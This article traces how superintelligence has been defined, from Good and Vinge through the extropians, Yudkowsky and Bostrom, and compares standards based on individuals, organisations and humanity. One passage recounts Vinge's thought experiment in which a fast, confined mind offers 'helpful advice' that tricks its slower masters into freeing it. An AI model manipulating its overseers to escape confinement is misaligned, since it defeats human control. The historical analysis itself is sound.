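# How superintelligence has been defined: smarter than the best human, or smarter than humanity

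## What does it mean to be smarter than humans?

Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. Most people who use the word today mean an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The idea has appeared in forecasts about machines since the 1960s, and later in arguments about their dangers. By 2025, companies and lawmakers were using it too.

"Smarter than humans" is an incomplete description because it doesn't specify which humans, by how much, or at what. A chess program beats every grandmaster, but few people would call it a superintelligence. Dictionaries don't settle these questions. Merriam-Webster's entry for *superintelligence* covers anything that surpasses "humans" in overall intelligence or in some particular measure of it. This leaves open which humans and, read generously, could include the chess program. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words*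 (2025) is stricter. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that is "much more intelligent than any human", which compares the machine with people one at a time.

### From God to machines

The word "superintelligence" is much older than the computer. *Superintelligence* (Nerlich, 2024), a post on a University of Nottingham blog, traces it through the Oxford English Dictionary. The earliest recorded use, from 1822, refers to "divine superintelligence", and in this sense a superintelligence was a being, usually God. From 1839 the word could also mean spiritual or paranormal insight into things beyond ordinary understanding. By about 1876 it could mean great intellectual power that people could have, and it was used in this sense in 1916 to mock the Germans for believing in their own superintelligence.

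The word "superintelligence" was applied to machines only late in its history. In a database of news articles, Nerlich found the first English example in a 1977 piece about Algis Budrys's science-fiction novel *Michaelmas*, whose hero steers world events with the help of a self-aware AI. By 1981 a newspaper had announced a coming debate about whether to create superintelligence in earnest. The word remained rare until about 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book with that title, and press coverage rose sharply around 2022, probably because of ChatGPT.

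Between the novel and Bostrom's book, much of the discussion took place among transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond present human limits. The extropians were one such group. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They chose "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the institute's mailing list in the mid-1990s.

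Two ideas from that milieu recur in the history of the definition. An upload is a human mind copied from a brain and run on a computer. Making one would involve scanning a brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons, and simulating that network on a powerful computer using models of how each type of neuron behaves. An upload on fast hardware might think far more quickly than any person without thinking any better, so anyone defining superintelligence has to decide whether speed alone is enough. The singularity is a supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change very fast or, on some accounts, impossible to foresee. The word had a looser sense at first. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but he did not mention intelligent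 machines.

### Which humans?

A full definition of superintelligence has to specify which humans are used for comparison, how much smarter than them it must be, across what range of fields, what time and resources each side gets, and what counts as one intellect. Writers have disagreed most about which humans to use.

Under the individual standard, a system must exceed the best single human in each field. Under the organisation standard, it must exceed the best human teams and institutions, such as a large company or laboratory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses this standard and requires performance beyond large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Under the humanity standard, a system must exceed all humans working together. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) uses this standard when it describes superintelligence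 as a system that could outdo 8 billion people cooperating on a task for a year.

Each of these is not necessarily harder to meet than the one before, because real groups sometimes do worse than their best member. In an experiment described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals*, Xinlan Emily Hu and colleagues gave 20 tasks to 1,231 people, who worked alone or in groups of three or six. Depending on the task, teams did anywhere from three times worse than the strongest individual to 60% better. They did well where everyone could recognise a right answer, as in making words from letters, and badly at writing and choosing an advertising slogan. An earlier experiment, *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), used a code-breaking puzzle, where everyone could also recognise a right answer. Groups of three, four or five needed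 fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone, but groups of five did no better than groups of three. Both experiments show that adding people does not automatically add ability, but they used tiny groups and short tasks, so we can learn little from them about what a pharmaceutical company can do in ten years.

*Superminds Test* (2026), a paper on societies of AI agents, defines collective intelligence with the same caution. A group has it only when its result beats what its best member achieves alone. Genewein and colleagues instead define the collective as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, drawing on the whole human population and using either an ideally sized team or just its best individual. Under this idealised definition, the three standards do increase in difficulty, from the best person to the best organisation to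 humanity. Humanity can give a problem to its best organisation, and an organisation free to recruit anyone can give it to the best person. A system that passes the humanity standard therefore passes the other two.

### How far ahead, and at what?

Most definitions express the margin with an adverb such as "much" or "far". *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead requires a superintelligence to lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, in nearly every kind of mental work. This standard still compares the AI with individuals rather than humanity, but it is demanding because the gap between an ordinary physicist and the greatest living one is already large.

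A statistical margin is a different thing. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligence, among other conditions, to beat teams of human experts in every family of tasks tested. For each family it computes

m = (q_A − q_H) / σ,

where q_A is the average quality of the system's work, q_H that of the expert team's, and σ the standard error of the difference between them. The system passes if m reaches a threshold, for instance 2. Now σ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks, so it shrinks as the test gets longer. Suppose the system leads by one point on average and the differences have a standard deviation of ten points. With 25 tasks σ is 2 and m is 0.5, a fail. With 400 tasks σ is 0.5 and m is 2, a pass, although the lead is the same single point. A margin of this kind measures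 how sure one can be that the system is ahead. It is a poor guide to how far ahead the system is, which is what "much smarter" seems to be about.

Definitions also differ in how many domains they cover. Genewein and colleagues require superhuman ability across virtually all domains of human activity. They exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each excels in only one domain. An expert survey carried out years earlier but reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) used a looser definition, machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". A machine that outperformed every lawyer and engineer but was very bad at diplomacy could meet the survey's definition but not the one from Genewein and colleagues.

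If the breadth requirement also applies to "human-level" AI, so that a machine must be at least as good as a human at every skill, then the first machine to qualify will in practice be much better than a human at many of them, as the research group AI Impacts (2014) pointed out. A machine's abilities need not improve together as they tend to in people, and a system may be far beyond us at arithmetic while it still lags at something a child can do. By the time its weakest skill reaches human level, many of its other skills will be well past it.

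### Time, resources and the single intellect

A comparison also needs rules about what resources each side may use. AI Impacts gives the example of a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. Whether to call it human-level depends on the purpose of the comparison. The running cost hardly matters if the concern is that the machine might do harm, but in a forecast about jobs, a human-level machine has to be as cheap as the worker.

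Time matters just as much, and Ngo includes it in his scale. A "one-hour" system beats most human experts who have one hour for a task, and a "one-month" system beats most who have a month. He extends the scale upwards by adding the number of people, n, so that a system at level (t, n) beats any group of n humans working together for time t. The scale can therefore express both the individual standard, such as one year and one person, and the humanity standard, such as one year and 8 billion people.

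The comparison also depends on what tools the humans have, because people with better technology can do more. Genewein and colleagues give the extreme case, in which humans match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. To rule this out, they limit the humans to the technology of 2010. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that technology, and it must finish at least about ten times faster. The choice of 2010 is arbitrary, but some such date seems necessary, because otherwise every advance in AI that people can use would also raise the standard AI has to meet.

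The definition also depends on what counts as one intellect. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, allowed that an ensemble of networked computers might be a superintelligence but denied that a company could be. The economist Glen Weyl holds nearly the opposite view, that superintelligence has existed in collective form for thousands of years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). The question is practical for AI systems because software can be copied perfectly. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances running in parallel. If one copy can match the best engineer, a million coordinated copies might match a very good engineering firm. Whether the system then meets the organisation standard depends on whether the copies are assessed individually or as a whole.

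### The best mathematician is not the best diplomat

Bostrom's early definition required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The best mathematician and the best diplomat are different people, so this demands more than any one human can do. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of a long online essay, makes this point about AI that works at top expert level in everything. No human has that kind of intelligence, and the essay likens it to a large collection of top experts combined. The comparison goes a little too far, because an AI could match each expert separately without matching what they can achieve together, when the mathematician checks the engineer's model and a hundred colleagues divide up the rest.

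Ngo's prediction that AI would soon beat "any human" at writing plans had the same ambiguity. He clarified that he meant beating any one person across many domains, which is easier than beating the best person in each.

The made-up scores below illustrate the difference. They assume that people, organisations and machines can all be measured on one scale, which continues past 100.

| Field | Best all-round person | Best specialist | Best organisation | System |
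|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80 | 95 | 98 | 97 |
| Law | 70 | 90 | 96 | 93 |
| Engineering | 75 | 92 | 99 | 94 |

The system beats the best all-round person by at least 17 points in every field. It also beats each specialist, by two points in mathematics and engineering and three in law, so it meets the individual standard if any lead counts. It fails the organisation standard in all three fields, narrowly in mathematics and by five points in engineering. The table has no column for humanity, but the system would fail that standard too, because humanity's best effort is at least as good as that of its best organisation.

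If the system's score in law dropped to 65, its average would be about 85, still ten points above the all-round person's 75. It would still count as smarter than humans if that meant "smarter overall than any one person". But it would fail the individual standard, which applies in each field, because the all-round person would outscore it in law.

The required margin can also reverse the result. With the original scores, if the median professional in mathematics scores 65, the best specialist is 30 points ahead. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, a superintelligence would have to lead the specialist by twice that gap, or 60 points. The system would therefore need 155, but it scores 97.

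## How did Good and Vinge describe greater-than-human intelligence?

Modern definitions of superintelligence go back to one sentence by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition opens a short section on the machine's value, but most of the paper is about the brain. Good thought the first such machine would probably be a large artificial neural network, and he wanted a theory of how real neurons store words and meanings so that its designers would have something to copy.

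### One man at a time

"Any man" compares the machine with each person separately. If M(a) is how well the machine performs an activity a, and h(a) is how well a person h performs it, Good requires

M(a) ≫ h(a) for every person h and every intellectual activity a,

where ≫ means "is far greater than". The machine never has to beat two people working together. This is the individual standard in a severe form, because Good wrote "all" where Bostrom's early definition has "practically every field". A machine that far outdid everyone at everything except poetry would not be ultraintelligent. "Far" excludes narrow wins as well. The system in the made-up table above, which leads the best specialists by two or three points, would probably fall short, though Good never said how big a lead would be enough. He also set no time limit and did not say what tools the man could use.

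Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

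### Groups and institutions in Good's paper

In the paper, Good never compared the machine with a group of people, an institution or the economy. He often used the word "economy", but he meant thrift, usually in the way a brain or a machine stores and handles information.

Good based his valuation of an ultraintelligent machine on C. F. Carter's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, while admitting that the value might turn out to be negative. He chose this figure because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and he did not estimate how many people's thinking it could replace.

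Good mentions human society only as an example of a large communication network that looks partly random. He theorized that small clusters of closely connected neurons stay active for a while after a thought has passed and help bring on the next one. He thought such clusters would occur naturally in any large, partly random-looking network, which tempted him to believe that a great many kinds of machine might behave intelligently if they had enough connections. He then returned to machine design without asking whether a society might also be intelligent.

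Good came closest to describing a collective intelligence when he discussed people working with computers. Until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, such partnerships would perhaps achieve the best intellectual feats, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. A chess player could already use a computer in this way, and Good expected the results to attract large grants for further work by about 1980. He saw these partnerships as a stage on the way to an ultraintelligent machine. He did not ask whether a partnership could be ultraintelligent, or whether the machine would have to outperform partnerships as well as unaided people. Testing a machine against partnerships can give a different result from testing it against unaided people, since it might far surpass every unaided chess player but only just beat a player with a good program.

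B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. Bowden's remark also suggests comparing one extraordinary machine with the many ordinary people one could employ instead, but Good's reply does not address that comparison.

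Good was less specific about the machine than about the man it had to surpass, and his definition does not specify how the machine works. He guessed that the first one would be "ultraparallel", with a huge number of parts working at once, and that tiny radio transmitters might connect its artificial neurons. But he allowed that reliable components might make this unnecessary, and he declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. He joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent, because a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's.

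### Vinge's first version

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, came to the subject partly through the difficulty of writing about the future. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces its main passage, which begins, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." After that, Vinge wrote, the world would pass far beyond human understanding. He believed this prospect already troubled science-fiction writers. In his view, anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

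"Our own" could mean the intelligence of a typical person, of the best person or of humanity together, and the passage doesn't specify which. In a 2001 interview quoted in the same entry, Vinge recalled the idea coming to him on a panel in 1982 and gave a lower threshold, saying that things would be very different very soon once anyone had made an intelligence merely equivalent to a human's.

### Four routes, one of them collective

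Vinge (1993) wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a NASA symposium in March of that year. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might come about, and Good's definition fits only the first.

| Vinge's route | What becomes superhuman | Under Good's definition |
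|---|---|---|
| Computers that are "awake" | A machine | Can qualify |
| Large networks that "wake up" with their users | Machines and people together | Cannot qualify, since people are part of it |
| Very close links between people and computers | A person with a computer | A stage on the way |
| Biological improvement of the intellect | A person | Another man to surpass |

The last row shows how much the two descriptions differ. If biologists made someone cleverer than anyone who had ever lived, that person could be the superhuman intelligence Vinge predicted. Under Good's definition, the same person would still be a man, "however clever", and would raise the level of intelligence the machine had to surpass.

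The network route counts a collective as a superhuman entity, with the network's human users as part of it. Vinge proposed research on this route. He called both it and close links between people and computers "intelligence amplification", and thought this was very likely an easier way to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because the hardest development problems were already solved in humans. One project was to use local networks to make human teams that "are more effective than their component members". He suggested regarding such a team's activity as a "combination organism". Software would supply something like rules of order, keep the group's attention on its task, share its databases and separate each member's expertise from his or her ego. These are sensible targets, because real teams often do worse than their best member.

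Vinge thought a larger collective was already at work on Usenet, a worldwide system of online discussion groups. He believed that the computer systems of the day would have broken down under their own complexity without the help Usenet's "group mind" gave the people who ran them. He did not call Usenet superhuman, but he said that the internet, as a combined human and machine tool, was advancing faster than anything else on his list of projects and might bring on the singularity first. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the slightly different version in *Whole Earth Review*, omits the Usenet remark and this prediction but keeps the four routes and the "combination organism".

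If a network and its users together can be "greater than human", then "human" must mean something smaller than the whole group, presumably one person. Vinge never said this, but his second route makes little sense otherwise. He also mentioned an internet that wakes up "along with all mankind". Since that entity would include everyone, it could not be compared with people outside it. It could be compared with individuals or with humanity before the network, but Vinge did not say which he meant.

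It is also unclear what "waking up" adds to doing better work. In notes from 2003, which appear with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), Vinge asked whether a compound of humanity and its technology would be self-aware, and wondered whether intelligence needs self-awareness only within a limited range of sizes. By 2008, his description of this route no longer mentioned waking up. Gizmodo summarised his scenarios from that year. In one, humanity, with its networks, computers and databases, becomes "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being". He again did not specify how effective it would have to be.

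### A faster mind and a better one

Vinge drew his best-known distinction while arguing about safety. K. Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine, inspect its results and use them safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with limited access to data, under masters who think a million times more slowly. While the prisoner thinks for a year, the masters experience about 32 seconds. Vinge thought that over a few years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

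The prisoner in this story is no cleverer than the reader, only faster. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. He contrasted it with strong superhumanity, which would take more than "cranking up the clock speed" of a mind like ours. He admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, and explained the difference with a dog:

> Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?

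At a million times normal speed, a dog's mind would live through those thousand years in less than nine hours, but it would gain only more experience of being a dog. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. So he took the gap between dogs and humans to lie in how their minds are built, and supposed that a similar gap could separate humans from a greater intelligence.

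The example shows that speed cannot make up for every lack of ability. It is a less convincing guide to what a fast human mind could do, because people, unlike dogs, can write down what they learn, study new subjects and build tools to help them think. A human-equivalent mind might make great progress in a thousand years of reading and experiment. Vinge had a partial answer elsewhere in the essay, where he argued that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At a million times normal speed, it would reach that state in a day or two of outside time. He also expected a weakly superhuman mind to "burn out in a few weeks", but gave no reason.

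Whether weak superhumanity meets Good's definition depends on the time allowed, which he didn't specify. If each had an hour, a competent but unremarkable mathematician running a million times faster than the best living mathematician would have 114 years of thinking time, and might well win. With no time limit, the faster one might never find what the better one would. Good, too, expected computer components to be about a million times faster than the brain's, but he thought the machine would probably still need to be ultraparallel, because so much of the brain works at once.

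Vinge wrote, "Most speculations about superintelligence seem to be based on the weakly superhuman model," but changed "Most" to "Many" in the *Whole Earth Review* version. He offered no survey in either version, so the remark is his impression. He thought people would make better guesses about the world after the singularity by considering the strong kind. Transhumanists soon adopted the distinction between weak and strong in their own definitions.

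Vinge's few suggestions about strong superhumanity make it hard to count minds. He thought strongly superhuman entities would probably communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a single self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem. Such an intelligence would likely be a "Society of Mind", a phrase he took from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, with some very competent components. Some of its parts might be roughly as intelligent as a person. Good compared one machine with one man, but it is not obvious what would count as one machine in an entity like this.

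### A fixed mark and an open one

Vinge quoted Good's definition in full and said that it captured "the essence of the runaway". He did not present his own views as a disagreement with Good. He did object that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He did not comment on Good's phrase "any man however clever". When Vinge reread the paper for his 2003 notes, he was struck that Good had anticipated close partnerships between humans and machines, even chess-playing teams.

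Good's definition sets a fairly definite human standard, the best person in each activity, but is vague about how far that person must be surpassed. Vinge's 1993 essay sets no such standard. A network or a person with a computer qualifies when it becomes "superhumanly intelligent", or when people may "reasonably" consider it so. A perfect score on an intelligence test cannot be the threshold, because Vinge thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get one in 1993, yet he still placed the singularity years ahead.

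Vinge's later wordings moved closer to Good's but did not settle whether the comparison is with one person or all of humanity. Elon University quotes him in *Wired* in 1995 on the arrival of things "even smarter than any human", which compares them with individuals. In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) predicted creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". That is as broad as Good's "all the intellectual activities", but "humans" could again mean one person or everybody. In the same notes, he still lists computer networks plus humanity as a route to superhuman intelligence, and observes that the human side can never exceed a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

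Good's definition covers only machines, so he would not call fifty researchers on a shared network ultraintelligent, even if they far outperformed every individual alive in every field. Vinge could call them a superhuman entity, but his essay gives no test for when they would become one. A machine that far outperformed every individual but lost to the fifty researchers would fully meet Good's definition, and nothing in Vinge's essay would disqualify it.

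## How did extropians and transhumanists define superintelligence?

The extropians had many words for minds greater than human, but their own glossary seems to have had no entry for superintelligence. Max More first compiled it in the early 1990s, mostly from new words that had appeared in the magazine *Extropy*. More (2001) posted a third version to the group's mailing list that December and remarked that the last real update was in 1994. The archived copy of his message has lost some lines, so a missing entry there would prove little. But a later and much larger copy, *Lexicon of Terms*, still has the definitions even where their headings are lost. It has only definitions of a longer human lifespan and of a slow singularity at the point in the alphabet where superintelligence should come.

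More used the word "superintelligence" in describing a "surge", his term for a singularity that takes months or years to unfold. He thought a surge might result if "superintelligent AI or augmented transhuman superintelligence" developed more slowly than some people expected. So for More, as for Vinge, an enhanced person could be superintelligent.

Several neighbouring terms in the two copies come close to a definition:

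| Term | Meaning | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Augment | A person with technologically expanded abilities | "The range of natural humans" |
| Posthuman | A person of "unprecedented" physical, intellectual and psychological capacity | Everyone so far |
| Artilect | An ultra-intelligent machine | None |
| Transcend | To become vastly superhuman | "Unaugmented beings", who could not understand the result |
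| Power | A posthuman entity of tremendous intelligence, perhaps one that has transcended | None |
| Jupiter-brain | A posthuman being of enormous size and computing power | None |

The entries that make a comparison compare one being with people as they are now. They don't require superiority in many abilities. An augment needs only one ability beyond the natural range, so someone with a perfect memory and ordinary judgement would qualify.

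The glossaries also had words for group minds. A "borganism" was an organisation whose members had merged their wills into a single conscious being. Anders Sandberg's *Word Page*, the glossary on Transhuman Page, defined a "distributed intelligence" as one spread over a large volume of space or a computer network, with no distinct centre. Neither entry covers how intelligent such a mind would be.

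The larger copy does include one numerical scale, the sentience quotient, which Robert Freitas proposed in a 1984 magazine article:

SQ = log₁₀(I / M),

where I is the amount of information a mind processes per second and M is the mass it needs to do so, in kilograms. Humans score about 13 and a Cray-1 supercomputer about 9. On a logarithmic scale, this means that a human processes ten thousand times as much information per kilogram. But size makes no difference to the score. Two equal brains process twice as much information as one and weigh twice as much, so together they still score 13, and so would all of humanity. A planet-sized computer would score no higher than a pebble made of the same material. Any machine that outscored the best individual would automatically outscore humanity as well, which is a good reason to think that the scale measures efficiency and leaves out much of what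 people mean by intelligence.

### Yudkowsky's transhumans and Powers

Few people on the list coined more terms than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Less than two hours after More posted his glossary, Yudkowsky (2001) posted a batch of definitions and asked why the extropians couldn't borrow Sandberg's. He defined a seed AI as one designed to improve itself repeatedly, with each round starting from the higher level the last one reached. Its makers would not need to build a mind that was "superintelligent from the start". He didn't define "superintelligent" either, and his definition doesn't require a seed AI to match any human when it begins.

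His older terms mostly started from the ordinary human. In 1996 he coined a word, after Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*, for any human with a mental enhancement that has a drawback. In 1998 he added "neurohack", which covered most biological ways of raising intelligence, from genetic engineering to extra brain tissue.

Yudkowsky used "transhuman" differently from More. In More's glossary, a transhuman is someone actively preparing to become posthuman, so an unenhanced person could be one. Yudkowsky applied the word to minds that were already more than human, including AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, written before July 2000, he gave the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the "old definition" of the singularity. He proposed working towards a world with one or more transhumans powerful enough "to prevent catastrophe" and to carry progress further. This standard describes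 what the mind must be able to do, without comparing it to any human. In practice it might be harder to meet than the individual standard, because a mind much cleverer than any person might still be unable to stop a war.

Yudkowsky took the term "Power" from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He used it on the list (Yudkowsky, 1998) in an exchange with Hal Finney, who had pointed out that an earlier Vinge novel seemed to describe a singularity without advanced AI. In Finney's reading, telepathy-like technology had been "binding everyone together into a super-intelligence". Finney compared even this group mind with the individuals in it, describing its powers as far beyond theirs. Yudkowsky agreed about the novel but expected AI to cause the real singularity, since his own methods for enhancing human brains would take years and would have to begin in infancy.

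In another message from that September, *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky measured a machine in units of human computing power. He imagined a crude imitation of a brain so wasteful that it used perhaps a tenth of the internet and still ran very slowly. Once it learned to program itself efficiently, it would need only one per cent of its hardware to match its earlier intelligence. It would then have "a hundred times human power at its disposal". A machine with a hundred brains' worth of computing could not necessarily do more than a hundred people, and it could do far less than all of humanity.

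Hibbert, Eder and colleagues also counted brainpower this way in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (frequently asked questions). They estimated the brain's power at 10¹⁷ bits per second. In 1998, for the cost of hiring one engineer, a company could buy about a hundred personal computers with a combined power of about 2 × 10¹² bits per second. Computers were behind by a factor of about 50,000, and if their performance for the price doubled every two years, they would catch up in roughly 32 years. The total brainpower of humans and computers would then begin to rise sharply. The calculation extends a comparison with one engineer to the whole world by assuming that brainpower can be added up.

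Only one of Yudkowsky's 2001 definitions mentions a group of people. He wrote that a Friendly AI must have the potential to become at least as philosophically enlightened as an intelligence derived from "a human or group of humans". This was a standard for the AI's moral understanding, which the AI had to equal but not surpass.

### Bostrom's sentence

By then Bostrom, who was also active on the list, had written the definition that lasted. In the early version of his paper, dated 10 December (Bostrom, 1997), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He named three abilities that it must have: social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity.

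Bostrom left open what the intellect was made of. It could be a digital computer, several connected computers or "cultured cortical tissue", and it need not be conscious. He later added that companies do not count.

"Much smarter" is as vague about the size of the lead as Good's "far". "The best human brains" most naturally suggests the individual standard. The plural could also mean the best brains working together, which would be a stricter standard, but nothing else in the definition suggests this. Bostrom also did not specify whether the humans may use books, notes and instruments, as they normally would.

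"Practically every field" allows for a few weaknesses, unlike Good's "all". The three named abilities make it hard for a narrow system to qualify. A machine that was brilliant at proving theorems but misunderstood people would fail on social skills. The named abilities also make the definition hard to test. A scientist's work can be judged by whether it proves fruitful, but there is no agreed test of general wisdom.

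### The Roman philosopher

Members of the extropian list soon tested the wording. In *Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI* (September 1998), Doug Bailey asked what a superintelligence could do that billions of humans could not do with enough time and resources. ("SI" and "HI" stand for superintelligence and human-level intelligence.) He imagined shutting a superintelligence in a room in the year 1600 with all the physics known at the time. He thought it would probably arrive at general relativity before 1915, when Einstein did. But humans got there too, by a longer and more tedious process, so the superintelligence might be more efficient but no more profound.

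Bailey then imagined a philosopher in Roman times using Bostrom's definition to judge the list's own members. They would know the scientific method and could use their laptops to multiply 90-digit numbers without visible effort, so the philosopher might well conclude that they were superintelligences. Bailey explained that people "as a collective" get round the limits of individual memory and time by accumulating knowledge, and that Einstein had in effect downloaded the work of his predecessors.

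The example poses a problem for any definition based on performance, because the standard set by the best individual humans changes over history. An ordinary modern engineer with a laptop might exceed the best human brains of Roman times in many fields. It is less clear that the engineer would exceed them in practically every field, since the laptop would not obviously improve two of Bostrom's three abilities, wisdom and social skills.

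Bostrom (1998) replied the same day with a distinction from psychology. Crystallised intelligence depends on a person's knowledge and conceptual tools, while fluid intelligence is closer to raw processing power. A gifted Roman child brought up today could do whatever Bailey could, so the Romans lacked only the knowledge and tools. No amount of education would make a present-day person the equal of a superintelligence, which would have more of both kinds of intelligence. Bostrom admitted that the line between the two kinds isn't sharp. His reply still answers Bailey fairly well, because it compares what two people could do after the same upbringing instead of what they can do today.

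Jamie Taylor took the opposite view from Bostrom about what could qualify. Taylor (1998) suggested that many humans might combine to form a superintelligence, and thought that the scientific community was already working towards this. Its members would first need better memories and a way of passing thoughts directly from mind to mind. A few months earlier, Dan Clemmensen (1998) had written that he expected the first superintelligence to be "a collaboration between one human and a computer", which would rapidly improve its computer half and might eventually drop the human. Neither man said whose intelligence the combination would have to exceed, or by how much.

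### Capacity and performance

Bostrom reworked his definition for a general introduction to transhumanism. In *FAQ* (Bostrom 1998), a draft entry he posted to the list in August 1998, he wrote that a superintelligence "greatly outperforms" the best human brains. He also added "a human brain augmented with extra circuitry" as an example of possible hardware. In version 2.1 of *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom 2003), which the World Transhumanist Association published in 2003, he defined a superintelligence as an intellect with "the capacity to radically outperform the best human brains". The range of fields and the three abilities stayed the same.

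He did not explain the changes, and they may be only a matter of style. But some machines would qualify under "capacity" and not under "outperforms". Bostrom thought a superintelligence might have to learn from experience as a human infant does. On its first day such a machine would outperform nobody, but it might already have the capacity to, just as the gifted Roman child had the capacity for modern physics. A machine that its owners kept switched off, or that refused to cooperate, would also qualify under the 2003 wording. However, a capacity is harder to observe than a performance, because someone would have to judge what the machine could do after an education it had not yet had.

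The FAQ also distinguishes between weak and strong superintelligence, closely following Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. Weak superintelligence is again a human intellect that only runs faster, perhaps as an upload. Bostrom thought strong superintelligence might come from something as simple as larger or better-connected networks of neurons, or might require a complete reorganisation of the mind.

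Weak superintelligence fits badly with the accompanying definition of superintelligence. Bostrom did not specify whose intellect would run faster, and speed alone might never make an uploaded clerk more scientifically creative than the best physicist or wiser than the wisest judge. The clerk would then be a weak superintelligence without meeting the definition.

### A patient human with enough paper

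Bostrom doubted that the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence was clear-cut. He had already argued this in his reply to Bailey, using the theory of computation. A computer program is a list of simple steps, and a person can carry out each step by hand. According to the FAQ, someone who lived long enough, made no mistakes and had enough scrap paper could compute anything that a computer can. If a strong superintelligence is a computation, as Bostrom thought it surely would be, a human could work through it step by step and get the same answers. It would then differ from a human only in speed, which was supposed to be the defining feature of weak superintelligence.

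By the FAQ's own figures, "long enough" could mean millions of years. It puts the brain's processing power at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ instructions per second. Even at the lower figure, a person carrying out one instruction per second would need more than three million years to reproduce one second of a human-equivalent machine's thinking. Eight billion people would need about three and a half hours if they could divide the work perfectly, but they couldn't, because many steps must wait for the results of others.

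The argument does expose a weakness in the comparison with dogs, which Bostrom borrowed to explain strong superintelligence. A human could in principle simulate a greater intelligence by following written instructions, but a dog cannot follow written instructions and so could not simulate a human, however long it had. The gap between humans and a superintelligence may therefore differ from the gap between dogs and humans.

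But the person with the scrap paper would not have become any smarter. *Lexicon of Terms* describes a similar case, John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by looking up rules in a library of books. Searle concluded that there is no real understanding in the room. His critics reply that the person and the rule books together could be said to know Chinese, even if the person doesn't. By the same reasoning, the superintelligence would be the person, paper and program together, with the person acting only as a processor. Somebody would also have to supply the program, which unaided humans might be unable to write.

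Bostrom himself gave the argument limited weight. He told Bailey that humans could in principle do everything a superintelligence could, but that its practical advantage might be so great that calling it qualitatively superior would be the "least misleading" description.

Others on the list attacked the distinction for different reasons. Brent Allsop (1998) objected that the randomly moving molecules of the early Earth were far stupider than a dog, yet produced both dogs and people, so stupidity can accomplish a great deal given enough time and parallel trials. He wanted to count a dog's DNA as part of its intelligence. This changes the unit of comparison from one dog's brain to a whole line of descent over millions of years, and does little to show what a single fast dog could think.

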